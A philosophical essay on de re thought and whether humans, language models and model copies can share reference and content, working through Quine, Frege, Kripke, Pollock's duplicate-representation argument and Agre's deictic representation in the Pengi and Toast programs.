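# Whether AI systems can share de re reference and content with their developers and with each other

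## Thinking of a particular object, and three ways of sharing the thought

A de re thought is about a particular object, and remains so even when the thinker describes that object badly. A de dicto thought is about whatever fits a description. The Latin phrases mean "about the thing" and "about what is said". Philosophers have long asked how a thought comes to be about one object, and whether two people thinking about the same object are thinking the same thing. John Pollock, a philosopher who also worked on artificial intelligence, held that two thinkers can share the object of a de re thought but never its content. The question is now also a practical one, because people and AI systems work together on particular invoices, patients and computer files, and AI systems hand such work to one another.

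Here, a thinker is any system, human or artificial, that uses representations to reason or act, whether or not it is conscious. A representation is an internal item, such as a mental symbol or a pattern of activity in a network, that stands for something. Its referent is the object it stands for.

### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

The modern discussion goes back to Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, one of whose early examples is the sentence "I want a sloop". The speaker may have his eye on a certain boat, or any boat may do, in which case what he seeks is "mere relief from slooplessness". Beliefs divide in the same way. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean either of two things, where ∃x reads "there is some x such that":

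- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)
- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

The upper line is de re because there is a certain person whom Ralph suspects. The lower line is de dicto, and most people believe the same on general grounds. Crane (2011), in *The Singularity of Singular Thought*, gives a more everyday example. I find my wallet missing and think that someone stole it, which would be true even if a whole team of pickpockets had taken it. Then I see a man leaving the table suspiciously and think that *that man* stole it, so I now have a particular person in mind.

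Quine's story about Ralph shows why de re thought is hard to describe. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and takes him for a spy. He also knows vaguely of a gray-haired man, a pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach, and he is sure that this man is no spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. It is hard to say whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy, because he believes it under one description and denies it under the other, and the description doesn't change which man the belief is about.

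Quine responded by recognising a second belief relation, with three places instead of two. It holds between Ralph, Ortcutt himself and the property of being a spy, whatever we call Ortcutt. The drawback is that Ralph also stands in this relation to Ortcutt and the property of *not* being a spy. Quine accepted that, and rejected only the further inference that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy. Ralph lacks a piece of information but has made no error of logic.

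### One object, two ways of thinking of it

Ralph has two representations with the same referent but different functional roles. A representation's functional role consists of what causes it to be used and what its use causes in reasoning and action. Seeing a brown hat in an alley causes Ralph to use one of them, which may lead him to telephone the police. He uses the other when someone mentions the town's respected citizens, and it leads to at most a polite nod.

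A way of thinking of an object is a mode of presentation, and a thinker can have several for the same object. The standard example comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. "Hesperus" names a body seen in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" one seen before sunrise, and both are the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. A rational person can believe that Hesperus is a planet and doubt that Phosphorus is. Frege concluded that the two beliefs differ in what the person thinks, because each name brings its own mode of presentation (he called it a sense) into the thought. Followers of Bertrand Russell disagree. As García-Carpintero (2025) describes their position in *Coordination*, the two beliefs have the same content, individuated by the planet itself, and modes of presentation help explain the believer's behaviour but are not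 part of what he believes.

This disagreement is partly about the word "content". Here it means what is thought, with contents distinguished finely enough that no rational thinker can accept and doubt the same one at once. Ralph's two beliefs about Ortcutt then differ in content by definition, but what makes them differ remains open.

Many philosophers describe the difference in terms of mental files. A mental file is a store of information that a thinker treats as being about one object, and Ralph has two for Ortcutt. On the standard account, which Goodman and Gray set out in *Mental Filing*, the information in a file does not determine which object the file is about, so a file full of mistakes can still refer to its object. The information does not determine the file's identity either, since someone could have separate files for Cicero and Tully (two names for one Roman) with identical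 entries.

The case for mental files is that they explain a certain kind of inference. Suppose Ralph learns that the man in the brown hat carries a camera, and later that the man in the brown hat speaks Russian. He concludes at once that somebody carries a camera and speaks Russian. If this inference required a further premise, that the man with the camera is the man who speaks Russian, Ralph would need another premise to connect that mention of the man with the earlier ones, and so on without end. So somewhere he has to treat two representations as about the same object without a premise that they are. Philosophers call this trading on identity, and call the relation between the two representations coordination. Trading on identity also occurs in reasoning about what to do. Someone who wants to see Hesperus and believes that Hesperus is visible looks up, but if she wants to see Phosphorus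 instead, looking up makes sense only if she also believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Goodman and Gray think that the mental file is a dispensable metaphor. Once a theory specifies which representations a thinker coordinates, and how the thinker's links to objects justify this coordination, they see nothing left for a file to explain. They accept that thinkers engage in mental filing but deny that this requires mental files. This is a useful caution when the thinker is a machine, since whether it keeps track of an object does not depend on whether we can find a file inside it.

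### How an object gets to be what a thought is about

A representation's anchoring is the event or process that first ties it to its referent. There are three main candidates for how this happens.

A thought may be about an object because the object fits a description. On the classical view of names, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) traces to Frege and Russell, a speaker associates "David Cameron" with a description such as "the Prime Minister who called a referendum on Brexit", and the name refers to whoever alone fits it. A few names do begin this way. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from 1970, Kripke gives the example of "Jack the Ripper", which the London police used for whoever had committed certain murders. But he argued that the view fails as a general account for two reasons. First, people often know too little. The man in the street can say of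 Richard Feynman only that he is "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people, yet he still uses the name to refer to Feynman. Second, what people believe may be false. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had really proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If the description determined the reference, everyone who knows Gödel only as the person who proved incompleteness would have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke concluded, and most readers agree, that they would have been saying something false about Gödel.

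A person who perceives an object can think about it without having a description that fits it. Michael Nelson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, compares two women. Sally works out on general grounds that there is exactly one person at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. Brenda watches Bill from her hotel room as he enjoys himself there. Both believe that the person at Disneyland is happy, but only Brenda's belief seems to be about Bill. The perceiver need not know or care much about the object. García-Carpintero (2014), in *Singular Thought*, quotes Ernest Sosa's example of a tourist who sees that a pagoda has six stories, though he had never heard of it and will soon forget it. Perception also lets a person keep track of an object over time. Goodman and Gray describe a birdwatcher who notes that a bird has a yellow bill, follows it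 across the sky, notes that it has a graduated tail, and identifies it as a yellow-billed cuckoo. She is entitled to combine the two observations because she never lost sight of the bird.

The remaining way depends on other people's use of a name. On Kripke's picture, parents name a baby and talk about the child to friends, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". This causal-historical chain is the sequence of uses that leads from a speaker's name back to the thing first given it. A speaker at the far end refers to Feynman because of the chain, even if he cannot remember where he heard the name. If he misremembers, the actual chain determines whom he refers to, not his beliefs about it. Kripke added the condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for what the previous speaker used it for. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark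 has started a new chain. Kripke claimed to offer only a better picture, not a theory, and he gave a difficult case himself. "Santa Claus" may lead back causally to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not referring to him.

The routes can combine, since someone has to perceive the baby, or describe the unseen planet, before there is a name to pass on. Philosophers disagree about whether a description is ever enough for a de re thought. Suppose Ralph reasons that there are finitely many spies, no two of the same height, and concludes that the shortest spy is a spy. If that counts as a belief about a particular person, the FBI should want to talk to Ralph, which is absurd. David Kaplan inferred that a de re belief requires a closer connection between the believer and the object. Liberals such as García-Carpintero allow that a description can sometimes support a de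 re thought. They explain the oddity by saying that reporting Ralph's belief as one about a particular person normally suggests he has some more interesting way of picking that person out. The dispute matters a good deal for AI because much of what a language model has to go on is descriptions.

### Same referent, same content, coordination

Two thinkers share a referent when their representations stand for the same object. They share a content when they also think the same thing about that object in the same way. In a talk abstract published by Universitat Pompeu Fabra, the philosopher Michael Devitt similarly distinguishes "coarse" sharing of referents from "fine" sharing of modes of reference.

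Coordination is a different relation between two thinkers, in which each treats the other's representation as about the same object as his own, without relying on a further premise that the object is the same. García-Carpintero borrows a test for coordination from Kit Fine, by which a conversation represents an object as the same only if nobody who understands the conversation can sensibly ask whether it is the same.

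Two people can share a referent without sharing the thought in either of the other two ways. Ines and Walter, for example, live in the same building. Most nights an idling engine wakes Ines, and from her window she can make out a white van. Walter knows the same van as the one that delivers for the bakery downstairs. When he mentions that the bakery is selling its van next week, Ines says she is sorry to hear it and goes out to buy earplugs, because she doesn't realize that this is the van that wakes her.

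Suppose the landlord sends every tenant the same letter, saying that a garage will tow a van from the courtyard on Friday. Ines and Walter each read it alone, and neither connects the van with any they know. Each thinks of it as the van mentioned in the letter and draws the same conclusions from what the letter says, so they share a content if any two people can. But Walter doesn't know whether Ines has read her letter. When she says "I hope they tow it", he can sensibly ask which van she means, so by Fine's test they are not yet coordinated.

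On Friday the two of them stand at opposite ends of the van. "It's leaking oil," says Ines. "It's unlocked, too," says Walter. Each concludes that there is a van here that is both leaking and unlocked, and it would be silly to ask whether they mean the same van. But she is looking at the rear doors and he is looking at the windscreen, so in one sense they think of it in different ways. If there were thick fog and two vans parked nose to tail, they would talk the same way and be wrong to assume they meant the same van. So we should ask whether two thinkers treat their representations as about one object, and also whether each has good reason to rely on the other.

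Philosophers disagree about how the last two grades relate. Prosser (2019) connects them in *Shared Modes of Presentation*, arguing that two people share a mode of presentation when their thoughts are transparent to each other in a certain way, and that shared words help bring this about. In later work he counts coordinated thoughts as the same thought even where one person would say "here" and the other "there". The reviewer in *Critical Notice*, a discussion of the 2025 collection *Sharing Thoughts*, doubts that communication requires a shared thought. If Ines and Walter have cooperated to make sure that they mean the same van, that may be enough for them to communicate, whether or not they share a thought.

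Others doubt that coordination between people exists. François Recanati confines it to one thinker at one time. Rachel Goodman points out that coordination within a single mind serves to stop the regress of premises. She sees no obvious regress between two minds, because a hearer can accept what a speaker tells her about *b*, add her own belief that *a* is *b*, and reason on from there. The reviewer replies that inference is too narrow a test. A hearer who takes the speaker's word that *b* is F treats her new belief as about the speaker's *b* before she infers anything. García-Carpintero likewise finds the evidence for coordination as clear between thinkers as within one. Goodman's point shows that the regress cannot by itself prove that people coordinate with each other. But the talk on the stairs still clearly differs from the talk in the courtyard, and we can use the word "coordination"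 to mark that difference without settling the theory of it.

### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large collection of text, split into short pieces called tokens. The network repeatedly predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights, the many billions of numbers that determine how it computes, to improve its predictions. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and to work as an assistant or an agent (a model that can take actions, such as searching files or sending messages). The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

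The prompt is everything the model receives as input for a particular task: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents, search results, and in many systems images. A model can discuss Feynman without a document about him in the prompt because it was trained on text about him. But everything it knows about an invoice that a customer uploaded this morning comes from the prompt.

As the network processes the prompt, it computes internal states, which are long lists of numbers for each token. It caches some of these and reuses them for the tokens that follow. The states depend on both the weights and the prompt, and they are lost when processing ends unless someone stores them or passes them on. An operator can run thousands of copies of one model at once. The copies have the same weights, but each has its own prompt and internal states, and information given to one copy doesn't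 reach another unless someone connects them.

The pairs of thinkers to consider include a model and its developers, a model and its user, two copies of one model, and two different models. For each pair, we can ask whether both think of the same object, whether they think of it in the same way, and whether each can rely on the other to mean that object. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

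## One thinker, two representations of one thing: Pollock's argument

Pollock's case against shared de re content rests on an example in which one thinker has two representations of a single thing. He gave the argument at length in *Language and Thought* (1982) and more briefly in *The Structure of Thought* (2004), an unpublished manuscript whose later sections are only notes. The manuscript also explains what he took a de re representation to be, and the argument is hard to follow without that explanation.

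### Thoughts as data structures

Pollock treats the mind as a program that runs on the brain, much as a word processor runs on a computer. A word processor creates, changes and deletes files and windows, though nobody would find a window by looking at the chips. Similarly, he takes thoughts to be data structures that a mind builds, holds for a while in working memory and then loses. Thoughts have parts, some of which have no further parts. For example, the thought that the apple is red has one part that stands for the apple and another that stands for being red.

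He compares these simplest parts to atoms in the programming language LISP. An atom is a bare symbol, and LISP has a built-in test for whether two occurrences are of the same atom. He thinks a mind can likewise simply tell that a symbol in one thought is the symbol it used in another. This ability explains trading on identity. If the thoughts "she lives in California" and "I will see her at Thanksgiving" contain the same symbol for the person, the thinker can combine them without a premise connecting the two.

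A de re representation is a simple symbol of this kind. Pollock's example is his thought about his daughter Erika. He could describe her as his first daughter, but if he had unknowingly had another daughter before her, his thought would still be about Erika. Any other description could fail in the same way. Pollock also rejects the suggestion that he thinks of her under one enormous description made up of everything he believes about her, because he finds nothing so complicated in his thought. He further argues that internal structure in the representation would serve no purpose. When we think of someone as "the tallest spy", the words in the description govern how we reason about that person. No property governs our reasoning about Erika in this way, because we could discover that she lacks any given property we took to be hers alone.

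The built-in test for whether two symbols are the same works only within one mind. A LISP program can check whether two of its own atoms are the same, but the check is meaningless for atoms in two different computers' memories. So something else must determine whether my symbol for Erika and yours are alike in content.

### Anchoring and re-anchoring

Pollock denies that a thinker's beliefs determine whom a symbol stands for, much as Kripke denied it for names. If a friend points out a stranger and then tells you invented stories about him for years, you are still thinking about that stranger, even if the stories happen to be true of somebody else. So the symbol's history must determine whom it stands for, and later uses normally keep the referent it was first anchored to. Pollock describes three kinds of anchoring.

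The simplest representation is perceptual. When a thinker sees an object, they form a percept, a visual representation of it, which they can use in a thought straight away. When the object is out of sight, a de re representation lets them keep thinking about it.

Descriptive anchoring is less common. Pollock takes his example from Elizabeth Peters's detective novels, whose heroine decides that a single master criminal is behind a series of thefts from archaeological sites. She gives him a name and begins to speculate about him. She starts from a description but could later revise it if she found out that a separate gang had committed one of the thefts. Pollock therefore sides with the liberals, who hold that a description can sometimes support a de re thought. In 1982 he added the condition that the thinker must have a good reason to believe that something fits the description, and that the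 facts must not undermine this reason. In his example, a guard whose sensors detect a small animal on the roof hears a meow and begins to think about "the cat on the roof". The sensors have actually picked up a squirrel, which meows in Pollock's example, and have missed a real cat that is also up there. The guard isn't thinking about that cat, even though it fits his description.

Linguistic anchoring happens when we understand what someone says. When Alfonse describes a road accident involving a white car, his listener can ask where the car was towed and go and find it, so the listener already has a particular car in mind. Pollock argues that this is not another case of descriptive anchoring, in which the listener would think of the car as "the white car Alfonse is telling me about". In his example, a man hiding in a closet overhears a muffled conversation about the accident. The speakers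 mention "the Bloo car", which belongs to the Bloo extermination company, and he hears "the blue car". He is still thinking of the car they mean, so the description "blue" cannot have fixed what he is thinking of. Nor is he likely to be using the description "whatever that utterance refers to", because people following a conversation rarely think about utterances. Instead, their minds automatically produce a new representation, much as seeing produces a percept. It refers to whatever the speaker was referring to, or to nothing if the speaker was referring to nothing.

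Pollock doubts that philosophers can say much more about how this works, and leaves the rest to psychology. Thinkers often can't say how their representations were anchored. Pollock, for example, knew some members of his profession but couldn't remember whether he had seen them before he heard about them.

The object that anchors a person's thoughts can also change over time. Pollock describes a novel, whose title he had forgotten, in which a man falls in love with a woman and leaves on a business trip. While he is away, murderers mistake her for her twin sister and kill her, and the twin takes her place. When the man first returns and thinks "she is tired tonight", he has a false belief about the dead woman. After years of living with the twin, he is surely thinking about the twin. The same can happen through reading alone. At a diplomatic reception, a friend points out a tipsy guest and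 wrongly says that he is the President of Aegelia. The narrator then follows the real President's career in the newspapers for years and forgets the reception. At some point his thoughts come to be about the President.

Both men had later contacts that would have anchored a new representation if they had not mistaken one person for another. Enough of these contacts can move the old symbol to a new referent, though Pollock does not say how many. They can also detach the symbol from its old referent without attaching it to a new one. Someone who confuses Aristotle with Aristotle Onassis, and reads equally about both, ends up with thoughts that are not clearly about either.

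### Two files against one

Here is an example of Pollock's central case, which he states abstractly. Nora works out that somebody must have been the first person to sail out of sight of land. She wonders about this person and decides that he or she was brave. Years later she still thinks now and then of this brave person but has forgotten about the sailing. Then she reasons her way to the same description again and, not realising that she has thought about this person before, begins to think about the first sailor afresh. Nora now has two representations, A and B, of one person. Tomas has gone through this reasoning only once and has a single representation of that person, C.

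The description contains no names or words such as "I" or "here". Pollock needs this restriction because he thinks the representations we use for ourselves and familiar particular things are already private to each of us. He also thinks we can hardly ever pick out an object in wholly general terms, so his case is unusual by his own standards.

In his 1982 book, Pollock argues that only functional role could give C the same content as A or B. Nora can tell by introspection that she is thinking of someone in one way and not another, but he doubts that it makes sense to compare how two people's thoughts feel. Even if it did, a match in feeling would not show that two representations do the same job, because the sensation that red things cause in me might be the one that blue things cause in you. Sameness of referent is too weak a test, since A and B have the same referent but differ in content.

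The argument then goes as follows.

1. A and B differ in content, because Nora can accept "that person was brave" when she thinks it with A and doubt it when she thinks it with B.
2. If C has the same content as A or B, it must be because they have the same role.
3. C has the same role as A and the same role as B.
4. So if sameness of role gives C the content of A, it also gives C the content of B.
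5. C can't have the content of both, since then A and B would have the same content, which contradicts step 1.
6. So C has the content of neither.
7. Sameness of role is therefore not enough for sameness of content. Since nothing else could connect the contents of two thinkers' representations, no two thinkers ever share a de re content.

The problem is that there are two equally good ways of pairing Tomas's representation with one of Nora's:

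```
     NORA                              TOMAS

      A  <------ mapping 1 ------+
                                 |
                                 C
                                 |
      B  <------ mapping 2 ------+
```

A mapping preserves role if whatever would make Tomas use C would make Nora use C's partner, and if that partner leads her to the same inferences and actions that C leads him to. Both mappings in the diagram preserve role. In other words, we could swap A and B throughout Nora's mind without changing any fact about roles.

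For example, the two square roots of −1, i and −i, are distinct but exchangeable in this way. If we swap them everywhere, every law of arithmetic remains true. If another civilisation had its own symbol for a square root of −1, we could not determine from its arithmetic whether the symbol stood for our i or our −i.

Pollock used the same pattern of argument in a 1987 article, quoted in the review *Pollock on How to Build a Person* (1993). He argued that no one could describe the felt qualities of experience in purely functional terms, because their essential roles are all isomorphic (they have the same structure). The reviewer adds that Pollock later seems to have dropped the objection without explaining why.

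### Do the roles really match?

If Nora actually accepts the thought with A and doubts it with B, A and B no longer have the same role, because only A leads her to conclude that there was once a brave person. If Tomas thinks that his sailor was brave, C is now more like A than like B. So if step 1 describes an actual doubt, steps 1 and 3 can't both describe Nora at the same moment. Pollock can say that step 1 needs only a possible doubt. While A and B still have the same role, Nora could come to doubt either thought and still accept the other, and that possibility is enough to make them differ in content. This saves the argument, but C will be equally like A and B only as long as Nora treats A and B alike.

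The forgetting in the story also breaks the tie between A and B. Nora no longer connects A with sailing, but she does connect B with it, so if Tomas remembers how he came to think of his sailor, C matches B. The tie returns only if Nora forgets a second time and Tomas forgets too, so that all three representations retain only the belief that the person was brave. What a representation does now is part of its role, and by that measure A and B differ from the moment Nora acquires B. Pollock overlooks this difference because he compares only origins. He asks whether two representations come from the same description, believed to fit something for the same reason, and says that this seems to be the strongest functional condition anyone could formulate.

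It might help to include the anchoring event in the role. Including only the kind of event changes nothing, since all three representations began with the same piece of reasoning. Including the particular event distinguishes A from B, because Nora formed them on different evenings, but Tomas formed C on yet another evening, so C matches neither. This proposal works better when two people share an event. If Nora and Tomas both hear Alfonse mention the white car, the same utterance anchors a representation in each of them, and any second representation that Nora gets from a newspaper has a different anchor.

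Still, a single event can anchor two representations. Pollock imagines seeing an apple through a half-silvered prism, which splits the light and gives him two identical percepts of it in different parts of his visual field. If he didn't know about the prism, he could trust one percept and dismiss the other. A second person sees the apple from the same perspective without the prism, and Pollock finds no way to decide which of his percepts hers should match. Re-anchoring is a harder problem, because we can't work out whom the lover is thinking of ten years later from the event that first anchored his representation. We would need the whole history of his contacts with both sisters, which no one else shares.

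Step 7 is the most doubtful part of the argument. Most people don't have duplicate representations of most things. If Nora had only A, there would be just one way to pair her representation with Tomas's, so it's unclear why the mere possibility of a duplicate should prevent them from sharing a content. Pollock would answer that if sameness of role were enough when there is no duplicate, it would be enough when there is one, and it isn't. But someone who believes in shared content could propose a stricter condition, that two representations share a content if they have the same role and neither thinker has a duplicate.

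This condition has an odd consequence. Suppose that on Monday Nora has only A, and that she and Tomas share a content. On Tuesday she acquires B. Nothing has happened to A or C, so if each keeps its content, they still share one, although A now has a rival. To avoid this, we must either say that Nora lost a shared content by acquiring a representation she never compared with A, or use the history of A and C to choose between A and B. The second option seems more sensible, but it means that something besides role helps to settle whether two thinkers share a content. Pollock assumes that nothing else does. He does not consider a direct link between two particular representations, like the one that would exist if Tomas had formed C while listening to Nora talk about the person she thinks of with A. That link would connect C to A and not to B, and theories that treat shared content as a kind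 of coordination use such links.

Another way to remove the ties is to count every belief as part of the role. Then A and B differ as soon as Nora believes one thing with A that she doesn't believe with B. But C will almost never match either, because no two people believe exactly the same things. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, shows how general this problem is. Suppose you and I both infer from "he is a bachelor" to "he is unmarried", but only you go on to infer that he is neurotic. If every inference counts, our symbols for bachelors are of different types. Counting only the inferences that everyone makes leaves too few to give each symbol a role of its own. Aydede finds no point between these extremes where roles are both shared and distinctive. The examples are general concepts, but the difficulty must be worse for particular people and things,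 because our information about them varies more.

Pollock met the same problem in the notes at the end of his manuscript. He felt forced to say that a concept such as *electron* changes whenever a thinker's settled beliefs about electrons change, which makes concepts "horribly unstable", so different people hardly ever share them. He accepted this because he thought communication didn't require shared concepts. But this supports a weaker conclusion than the duplicate argument was meant to establish. If every belief helps determine content, people fail to share contents because they differ, and two thinkers with no differences, such as two fresh copies of one neural network, would share them. To show that sharing is impossible in principle, Pollock needs to define roles coarsely enough that two representations can have the same one, and he gives no reason for defining them that way.

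### Could there be perfect duplicates?

Step 3 also assumes that one mind can contain two representations with exactly the same role. Kit Fine relied on the same assumption for a different purpose. Gray describes Fine's example in *Indistinguishable Senses*. A woman lives in a universe that is perfectly symmetrical about her centre of vision. She sees one man, Bruce, as if he were two, and forms exactly the same beliefs about each supposed man. She doesn't think of the two sides as "left" and "right", since that would introduce an asymmetry. Her thoughts about Bruce fall into two sets, and she coordinates thoughts within each set but not across the sets. Fine sees no difference in mode of presentation that could explain why. He concludes that coordination is a basic relation between representations and does not consist in their having the same mode of presentation.

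Gray replies that Bruce sees the woman in two parts of her own visual field. Even if Bruce has no concept of left and right, she can follow one image as it moves without following the other, and each image guides her actions differently. That could be a difference in mode of presentation, though she couldn't put it into words.

The same reply applies to a case in David Austin's 1990 book *What's the Meaning of "This"?*, in which a man looks through two tubes, one at each eye. He sees what seem to be two identical red spots and wonders whether this one is that one. Both tubes point at the same spot, but closing one eye removes only one of the images. The reply also applies to Pollock's prism case. One of his percepts would lead him to reach to one side for the apple and the other would not, so the percept of someone without the prism, who reaches straight for it, may well be closer to one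 than to the other.

A better example would have no such differences. Gray discusses one by the philosopher James Pryor, about an alien called Flugh with many eyes on long stalks. Flugh doesn't always experience what the different eyes see as parts of one space. He has two matching experiences of a sphere, and neither seems to be above or beside the other. There is only one sphere, and perhaps only one eye sees it, while a glitch in Flugh's brain produces the second experience. Gray argues that if new information from one eye goes to only one set of beliefs, or if only one set can make a particular stalk move, the sets still differ in role. To get a perfect duplicate, we have to rule out every such difference.

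Once we have done so, Gray doubts that anything still makes them two. Compare Mira, who has two perfectly matched sets of beliefs about one object, with Una, who has only one set. Whenever beliefs in one of Mira's sets explain something she does, the matching beliefs in the other explain it equally well, and any reason she has to add a belief to one set is also a reason to add it to the other. So Mira and Una will always act alike, and Mira merely believes some things twice.

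Gray illustrates the point with a notebook. A clerk writes "Venus is visible" on one page, and a prankster's carbon paper copies it onto another. If the clerk answers questions by searching the pages from a random starting point, the copy doesn't change any answer, and it seems natural to say that the notebook contains one piece of information written twice. Suppose instead that each page belongs to a different colleague, who bets on what is written there. Then the copy causes an extra person to bet, so the notebook contains something new.

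If Gray's view is right, either step 1 or step 3 of Pollock's argument is false in Nora's case. Step 1 is false if nothing distinguishes the roles of A and B, because she then has one representation stored in two places. If something does distinguish them, step 3 is false.

I doubt that this dilemma is quite as tight as it looks. Mira's two sets stay matched only because whatever enters one also enters the other. Nora's memory needn't be so orderly. If she hears tomorrow that her brave person had a sister, she may store the news with A or with B by chance. If she later hears that the person had a brother, and stores that with the other representation, she won't conclude that anyone had both. Una could never miss the connection in this way. This gives us some reason to count two representations even before they diverge. Gray could reply that such a chance event doesn't give Nora a *reason*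 to treat the two representations differently, and that modes of presentation are supposed to explain reasons.

Ordinary duplicates don't raise this puzzle, because they contain different information. In the standard example, from Kripke, a man has heard of Paderewski as a musician and, separately, as a politician, and doesn't realise that they are the same person. Gray thinks this difference in information is enough to make the representations distinct. It also breaks Pollock's tie, because someone who knows Paderewski only from his recordings has a representation much more like the man's musician representation than his politician one.

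### Communication without a shared thought

Pollock thought we can tell each other about particular people and things even if nobody can have anyone else's de re thoughts, because communication doesn't require passing a thought from one person to another. On his view, a speaker's words need only produce in the hearer a thought "appropriately related" to the speaker's own, which is a much looser relation than sameness of content. He didn't define this relation in the manuscript, but he did write that when a hearer understands correctly, the hearer's new representation stands for whatever the speaker was talking about.

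The 1982 book gives a more exact account. Pollock distinguishes the *sent proposition*, which is what a speaker must believe if he is sincere, from the *received proposition*, which is what a hearer comes to think on understanding him. ("Proposition" here means roughly what "content" has meant so far.) The two can differ, but the speaker and hearer share a *statement*. We can specify a statement by listing, for each set of circumstances, which propositions a given person could send in making it and which a given person could receive in understanding it. The propositions listed for any one set of circumstances must be all true or all false.

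Suppose a professor spends a semester teaching two students about Leibniz. The students then tell others that Leibniz was an important political figure. They may be thinking of him as the man their professor talked about all semester, which is not how the professor thinks of him. Yet they are repeating the professor's statement, and anyone who denied it would be contradicting all three of them. Pollock concludes that a proper name conveys only part of what the speaker believes and leaves out the speaker's own way of thinking of the person.

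But two speakers can refer to the same thing without making the same statement. In Pollock's example, a friend demands the name of a famous physicist. Pollock says that Richard Feynman is one, and the friend hurries next door to pass this on, thinking of Feynman only as the man Pollock just mentioned. Because the friend's use of the name depends on Pollock's, the two are sure to be talking about the same man if they are talking about anyone. Pollock calls such uses *convergent*. Convergence extends along chains of speakers, so people who have never met can make the same statement with a name. By contrast, if two people independently gave the same baby the same name, and each passed it on to different friends, the uses in the two groups would refer to the same child without being convergent.

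Pollock's account therefore includes something that speakers share and that is more fine-grained than the referent. A philosopher who called it shared content would disagree with Pollock partly about the word. It does not meet this report's standard for content, because a person could pick up the child's name from both groups of friends, or twice from one group, and so form two representations and accept with one what she doubts with the other. But such duplicates need not interfere with communication. If Nora had two representations of Feynman, both acquired from other people's use of his name, and Tomas told her that Feynman was a physicist, she could understand him with either one, and he would have no reason to care which she used.

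## Two robots running one program: the same role, different objects

Pollock's duplicate argument requires one thinker with two representations in the same role. Two robots with the same program raise the opposite problem. Each robot has a representation of the cup it is holding, and the two representations have the same role but are of different cups.

### The flashlight in the car

The problem is easiest to see in a style of AI programming from the late 1980s. Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) describes a program that plays a video game without an explicit model of the game's world. Agre's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), gives the fullest account of the theory behind it.

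A conventional program gave each object a name such as CUP-37, which stood for that cup whatever anyone was doing with it. Agre proposed to represent an object by its relation to the agent and its part in what the agent is doing. He called this deictic, or indexical-functional, representation and wrote the representations as hyphenated phrases, such as *the-cup-I-am-drinking-from*. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill later gave the example of a driver who represents a flashlight as *the-flashlight-I-keep-in-the-car* and not as FLASHLIGHT-13. The driver always puts it back in the same place and keeps its batteries fresh, and these habits maintain the connection between the representation and the flashlight.

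Agre warns against reading these phrases as descriptions. They are labels for the theorist's convenience, and the representations themselves, like Pollock's simple symbols, have no internal structure. But Pollock's symbol for his daughter normally keeps referring to her, whereas *the-cup-I-am-drinking-from* refers to whichever cup the agent is drinking from at the time. If Monday's CUP-37 and Tuesday's CUP-38 have no salient differences, the agent can't tell them apart. Agre thought this was an advantage, because whatever the agent learns about dealing with an empty cup on Monday applies on Tuesday without further reasoning.

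### How Pengi plays

In the game Pengo, the player steers a penguin among ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube into it, but the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking an ice cube into it.

A conventional program would keep a list of BEE-34, BEE-35, ICE-CUBE-61 and so on, and update it as they moved. Pengi has no such list. The part that decides what to do consists entirely of logic gates and has no memory. A separate visual system can put markers on a few things on the screen and check, for example, whether anything lies between two of them. Pengi's best trick deals with a bee that isn't in line with any ice cube:

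1. The visual system finds an ice cube that the penguin could kick against a second one. A sliding cube stops dead when it hits another, and this one would stop in line with the bee.
2. The penguin kicks the first cube, and a marker follows it. The visual system scans ahead from this marker and puts another on the first thing in the cube's path, which is now *the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with*.
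3. The cube stops. The visual system now detects a cube, a bee and a clear channel between them, so the penguin moves behind the cube and kicks it at *the-bee-I-am-attacking*.

Pengi has no stored plan in which step 3 follows step 2. It would kick the cube the same way if a bee had happened to leave it there. The circuits also work the same way whether the marker is on BEE-34 or BEE-35. Agre reported that Pengi played a little better than he did.

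Agre and Horswill later separated role from object mathematically, in an analysis of Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook. They start with a policy *p*, which specifies what to do in a simplified kitchen with one egg and one pan: break the egg, beat it, heat it. A binding π then assigns the roles of "the egg" and "the pan" to a particular egg and pan in the full kitchen. The cook's behaviour in the full kitchen is

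p_π = A_π ∘ p ∘ π

This reads from right to left. The binding π extracts the state of the chosen egg and pan, *p* selects an action, and A_π converts it into an action on that egg and that pan. To cook a different egg, the program changes π but not *p*. In one arrangement Agre and Horswill describe, the cook turns back and forth between two work areas and works on whichever egg is in front of it. It cooks both eggs, though nothing in *p* represents that there are two.

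### Four combinations of role and object

Suppose a red robot and a green robot are washing dishes in a café, each holding a different cup. They run the same code, and each has a representation *the-cup-I-am-holding*. In Agre and Horswill's terms, they have the same *p* but different bindings. Their representations have the same role if we describe it generally, as a response to whatever cup is in the gripper. If we counted the particular cup as part of the role, representations of different objects could never share a role.

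The robots can also represent one cup in different ways. If the red robot is drying a cup that the green robot is waiting to put away, the cup is *the-cup-I-am-holding* for one and *the-cup-I-am-waiting-for* for the other. If they instead carry a trophy cup together, each holding one handle, both the role and the object are the same.

Whether the two robots share a content depends on which theory of content is right. On a pure role theory they do, because their thoughts play the same role. On the Russellian view they don't, because their thoughts are about different objects. A third view requires both role and object to match, so it also implies that they don't. Pollock held that two thinkers never share a de re content.

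| Case | Object settles content | Role settles content | Both must match | Pollock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same role, same object (carrying the trophy) | Shared | Shared | Shared | Not shared |
| Same role, different objects (each holding its own cup) | Not shared | Shared | Not shared | Not shared |
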